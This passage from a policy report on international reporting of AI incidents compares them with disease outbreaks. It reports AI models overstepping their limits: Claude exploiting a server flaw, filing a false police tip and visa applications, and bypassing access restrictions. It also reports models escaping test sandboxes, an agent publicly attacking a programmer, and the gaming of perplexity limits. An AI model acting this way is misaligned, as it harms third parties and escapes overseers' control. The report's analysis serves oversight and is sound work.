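3. Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
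5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm?
6. Does containing it require help from other countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A "yes" at step 3 puts an incident at the level Gomez and colleagues call "escalate", which means that it needs international coordination at once, even if nobody has been hurt. They modeled this step on the IHR's list of diseases that governments must always report. An incident can also reach this level if it does severe harm and spreads across borders. Lesser warning signs lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering help. Other incidents need no international response.

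The researchers applied the test to ten incidents:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked hackers using Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries |
| Escalate | Thousands of people using Grok, another AI model, to make sexual images of real people without consent |
| Escalate | Psychological harm to chatbot users |
| Escalate | Russian influence campaigns using AI-written fake news |
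| Escalate | Russian-linked websites planting propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents |
| Alert | An AI agent publicly attacking a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged poison plot in India, with no confirmed role for AI |
| Discard | Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets |
| Discard | OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

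The test worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the hacking campaign. It worked less well for harm that builds up slowly. Grok users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, but each image might count as only moderate harm. Judging the images together at step 4 solved part of the problem. Even then, when the researchers applied their severity scale literally, neither the images nor the psychological harm scored high enough in any single category to be escalated, so the researchers had to use some judgment.

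Ten selected cases cannot show how often the test would give the right answer, and the people who designed the test also judged the results. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The test also excludes military incidents wherever the law does, although these are among the incidents rival states might most want to hear about.

### Why waiting for harm misses warnings

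Most of the reporting triggers in the AI Act and SB 53 require that harm has already happened. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights. The company may notice the theft within hours, but SB 53 treats it as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm. That harm might come months later, in another country, from someone running the copy on their own computers. The company would not see the harm, and the police investigating it might not know that AI was involved, so nobody would connect it to the theft in time to report it.

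Gomez and colleagues think a danger should be reported before it causes any harm if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results. The IHR treat smallpox this way because waiting to see whether one case spreads would waste time that others could use to contain it.

The researchers found only one reporting trigger in the two laws that clearly applies even if no harm has occurred. SB 53 requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

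Rules that apply earlier would cause more false alarms. Companies try to provoke dangerous behavior in tests, and a regulator who received every result would soon stop reading them. So the researchers keep their list of immediate triggers short and focus it on behavior in public use. That focus may be too narrow, since several of the most worrying incidents of 2026 began as tests that reached the real internet.

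Slow harms need a different reporting trigger. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that required a report whenever such harm existed would apply constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the usual rate of harm and reporting sudden rises, much as health officials look for more fever cases than are normal for the season. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, because each now uses its own definitions.

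### Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its browsing tool.

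One case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a model told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

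That was 81 days after the event. Anthropic probably took most of that time to detect the incident. According to the White House, Anthropic discovered its incidents involving government systems in late September. If the false tip was one of them, it went unnoticed for about ten weeks, and Anthropic then took a week or two to tell the police.

Another incident took even longer to come out. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model submitted one American visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. The department learned of the applications from Anthropic on 8 October and had not processed any of them.

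None of these actions seems to have caused the kind of harm that triggers a report under the AI Act or SB 53, so Anthropic probably disclosed more than those laws required. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

Still, the company made the main judgments itself, including that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. A foreign government could read the report but would have struggled to tell whether its own websites had the same weaknesses.

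### What a company or its government could lose

Companies have some of the same reasons to stay silent about AI incidents as governments have about outbreaks, the most obvious being lost business. The discovery of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 kept the model off the market for 19 days. Any company that finds a similar flaw in its own model now knows it might lose sales if it tells the government.

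Disclosure can also bring regulation. On the day of Anthropic's October report, the White House's AI task force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. It called this "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues note, did not say what penalties companies would face for keeping quiet. Within days, senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were urging the government to require safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Other companies had also disclosed incidents in the preceding months, so Anthropic's report was probably only one of the causes.

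A travel ban mainly hurts the country it names, but regulation such as a new reporting rule also applies to a company's competitors, so an honest company doesn't fall as far behind. Those competitors may still pressure it to say less.

Rivalry can even encourage disclosure. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet, and published them just over a week after OpenAI's announcement. Once one company has admitted a problem, others risk more by not looking for it, and their own admissions seem less unusual.

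Companies also face the disclosure dilemma, because a useful description of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape. Their home governments worry about this even more. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump told American agencies to protect advanced models and data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). A detailed warning to China about a stolen or uncontrolled model could reveal what the model can do, how poorly its owner had guarded it and how American intelligence learned of the incident.

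The home government also has an industry to protect. If Washington told European regulators that an American model was dangerous, they might restrict it, much as importers banned pork from countries that reported influenza. Washington might prefer that the company fix the model quietly. This would work for a flaw the company can repair on its own servers, but not for stolen weights or a vulnerability in other people's computers.

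Governments can gain from warning each other. Many countries use the same few models, so a fault found in one country may already exist in the others. A state that shares a warning may also get one in return. But this exchange is weaker when nearly all the leading companies are in two countries, because most governments would have few warnings of their own to offer.

### Could a shared measure give early warning?

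Companies might find it easier to share a number than the details of an incident. For example, they could publish the perplexity, a standard measure in AI research, of each new model. They could also agree on limits on it that a company could cross only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces of text that actually came next, then

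perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity has some advantages as a warning signal because a company can calculate it before releasing a model, and publishing it reveals much less than publishing the weights or training methods. The missile-warning center planned for Moscow would likewise have shared processed reports to reveal less.

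But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and companies could easily game it. Two models may predict text equally well, yet one may be far better at breaking into computers because it has had more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. A company close to a limit could add more of this training while keeping perplexity steady, or report a weaker model than its best one. The score also depends on the text used, since a model predicts passages it has already seen unusually well.

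A neutral tester could prevent some of this by running every company's best model on the same secret, newly written text. Companies would have to show the tester the probabilities their models assign to the text, but not the models' weights. Using secret, new text would make the measure harder to cheat, but it would still miss abilities that come from practice. The measure would also show only that models in general were becoming more powerful. It would not have revealed the false police tip, which came from one of Anthropic's less powerful models.

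Perplexity may be more useful as a reason to ask questions than as a limit. If it fell suddenly, other governments would know that something important had changed and could ask for results from more specific tests. Companies would also have less reason to manipulate the measure if no penalty depended on it.

### A center for sharing, and inspections

Reports of actual incidents need a more private channel. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents as the second most important measure for securing AI, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage.

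Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI information-sharing center. Its members would be the leading American AI developers, the companies that run their data centers, and agencies such as the NSA and FBI. Companies would share incident reports, newly discovered attack methods, and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The government would tell them which foreign groups were behind attacks, what software flaws those groups might use, and when an operation was under way.

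This gives companies something in return for reporting, which most incident laws do not. It also addresses the risk that competitors will break antitrust law by exchanging sensitive business information. Existing exemptions for cybersecurity may not cover attacks particular to AI, such as planting harmful examples in training data, so Banerjee and Aarne want an explicit exemption for sharing information about them. The companies already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but the government does not take part and the arrangement lacks this protection.

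The center might struggle to find a strong sponsor. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the department's own cybersecurity agency has no visible role in that task force. The larger problem for other countries is that all the proposed members are American, so the center could help the US government learn of an incident sooner without giving the Indonesian or German government any right to be told.

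*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with inspections, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of AI far smarter than people. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². It would also track advanced AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites.

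Governments would check one another through short-notice inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices could report whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one, so fewer inspectors would have to be on site. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

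The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers another way to protect secrets. A state can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but the inspected country may cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go. No state asked for such an inspection in the first 25 years. Governments may have feared a political fight, or an inspection of their own sites in return.

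A chip inspection would also provide different information from an incident report. It could show that a country was secretly training a large model, but the 20 visa applications would have used too little computing power to stand out.

### Incidents that leave no outside trace

Disease outbreaks eventually become visible because infected people travel and fill hospitals, but evidence of an AI incident may remain in one company's records. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies Claude had broken into had not noticed. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for almost 12 weeks and had no reason to connect it with AI.

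The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects press reports and sorts them into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) shows that the monitor labeled a 2026 leak of some of Anthropic's source code a hazard. The monitor works somewhat like ProMED or EIOS, but it can find only what journalists already know.

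In the earlier worked example, this makes silence much more attractive. With help worth 20 and an extra penalty of 30 for being caught, a state that expected a 50% chance of exposure would report if the penalty for reporting was no more than 70. If the chance of exposure was 10%, it would report only if that penalty was below about 26. The numbers are invented, but a company facing the same choice would need much more reward for reporting or much less to fear from it.

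Employees may be the best substitute for a neighbor's laboratory. They can see the records, and SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers. But few people at a company may know about an incident, and employees of a secret government project could go to prison for talking.

Companies often keep transcripts of what their AI models did, so investigators can look for an incident months later, whereas nobody can go back and test a patient who was never sampled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth break-in in August, seven months after it happened. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.
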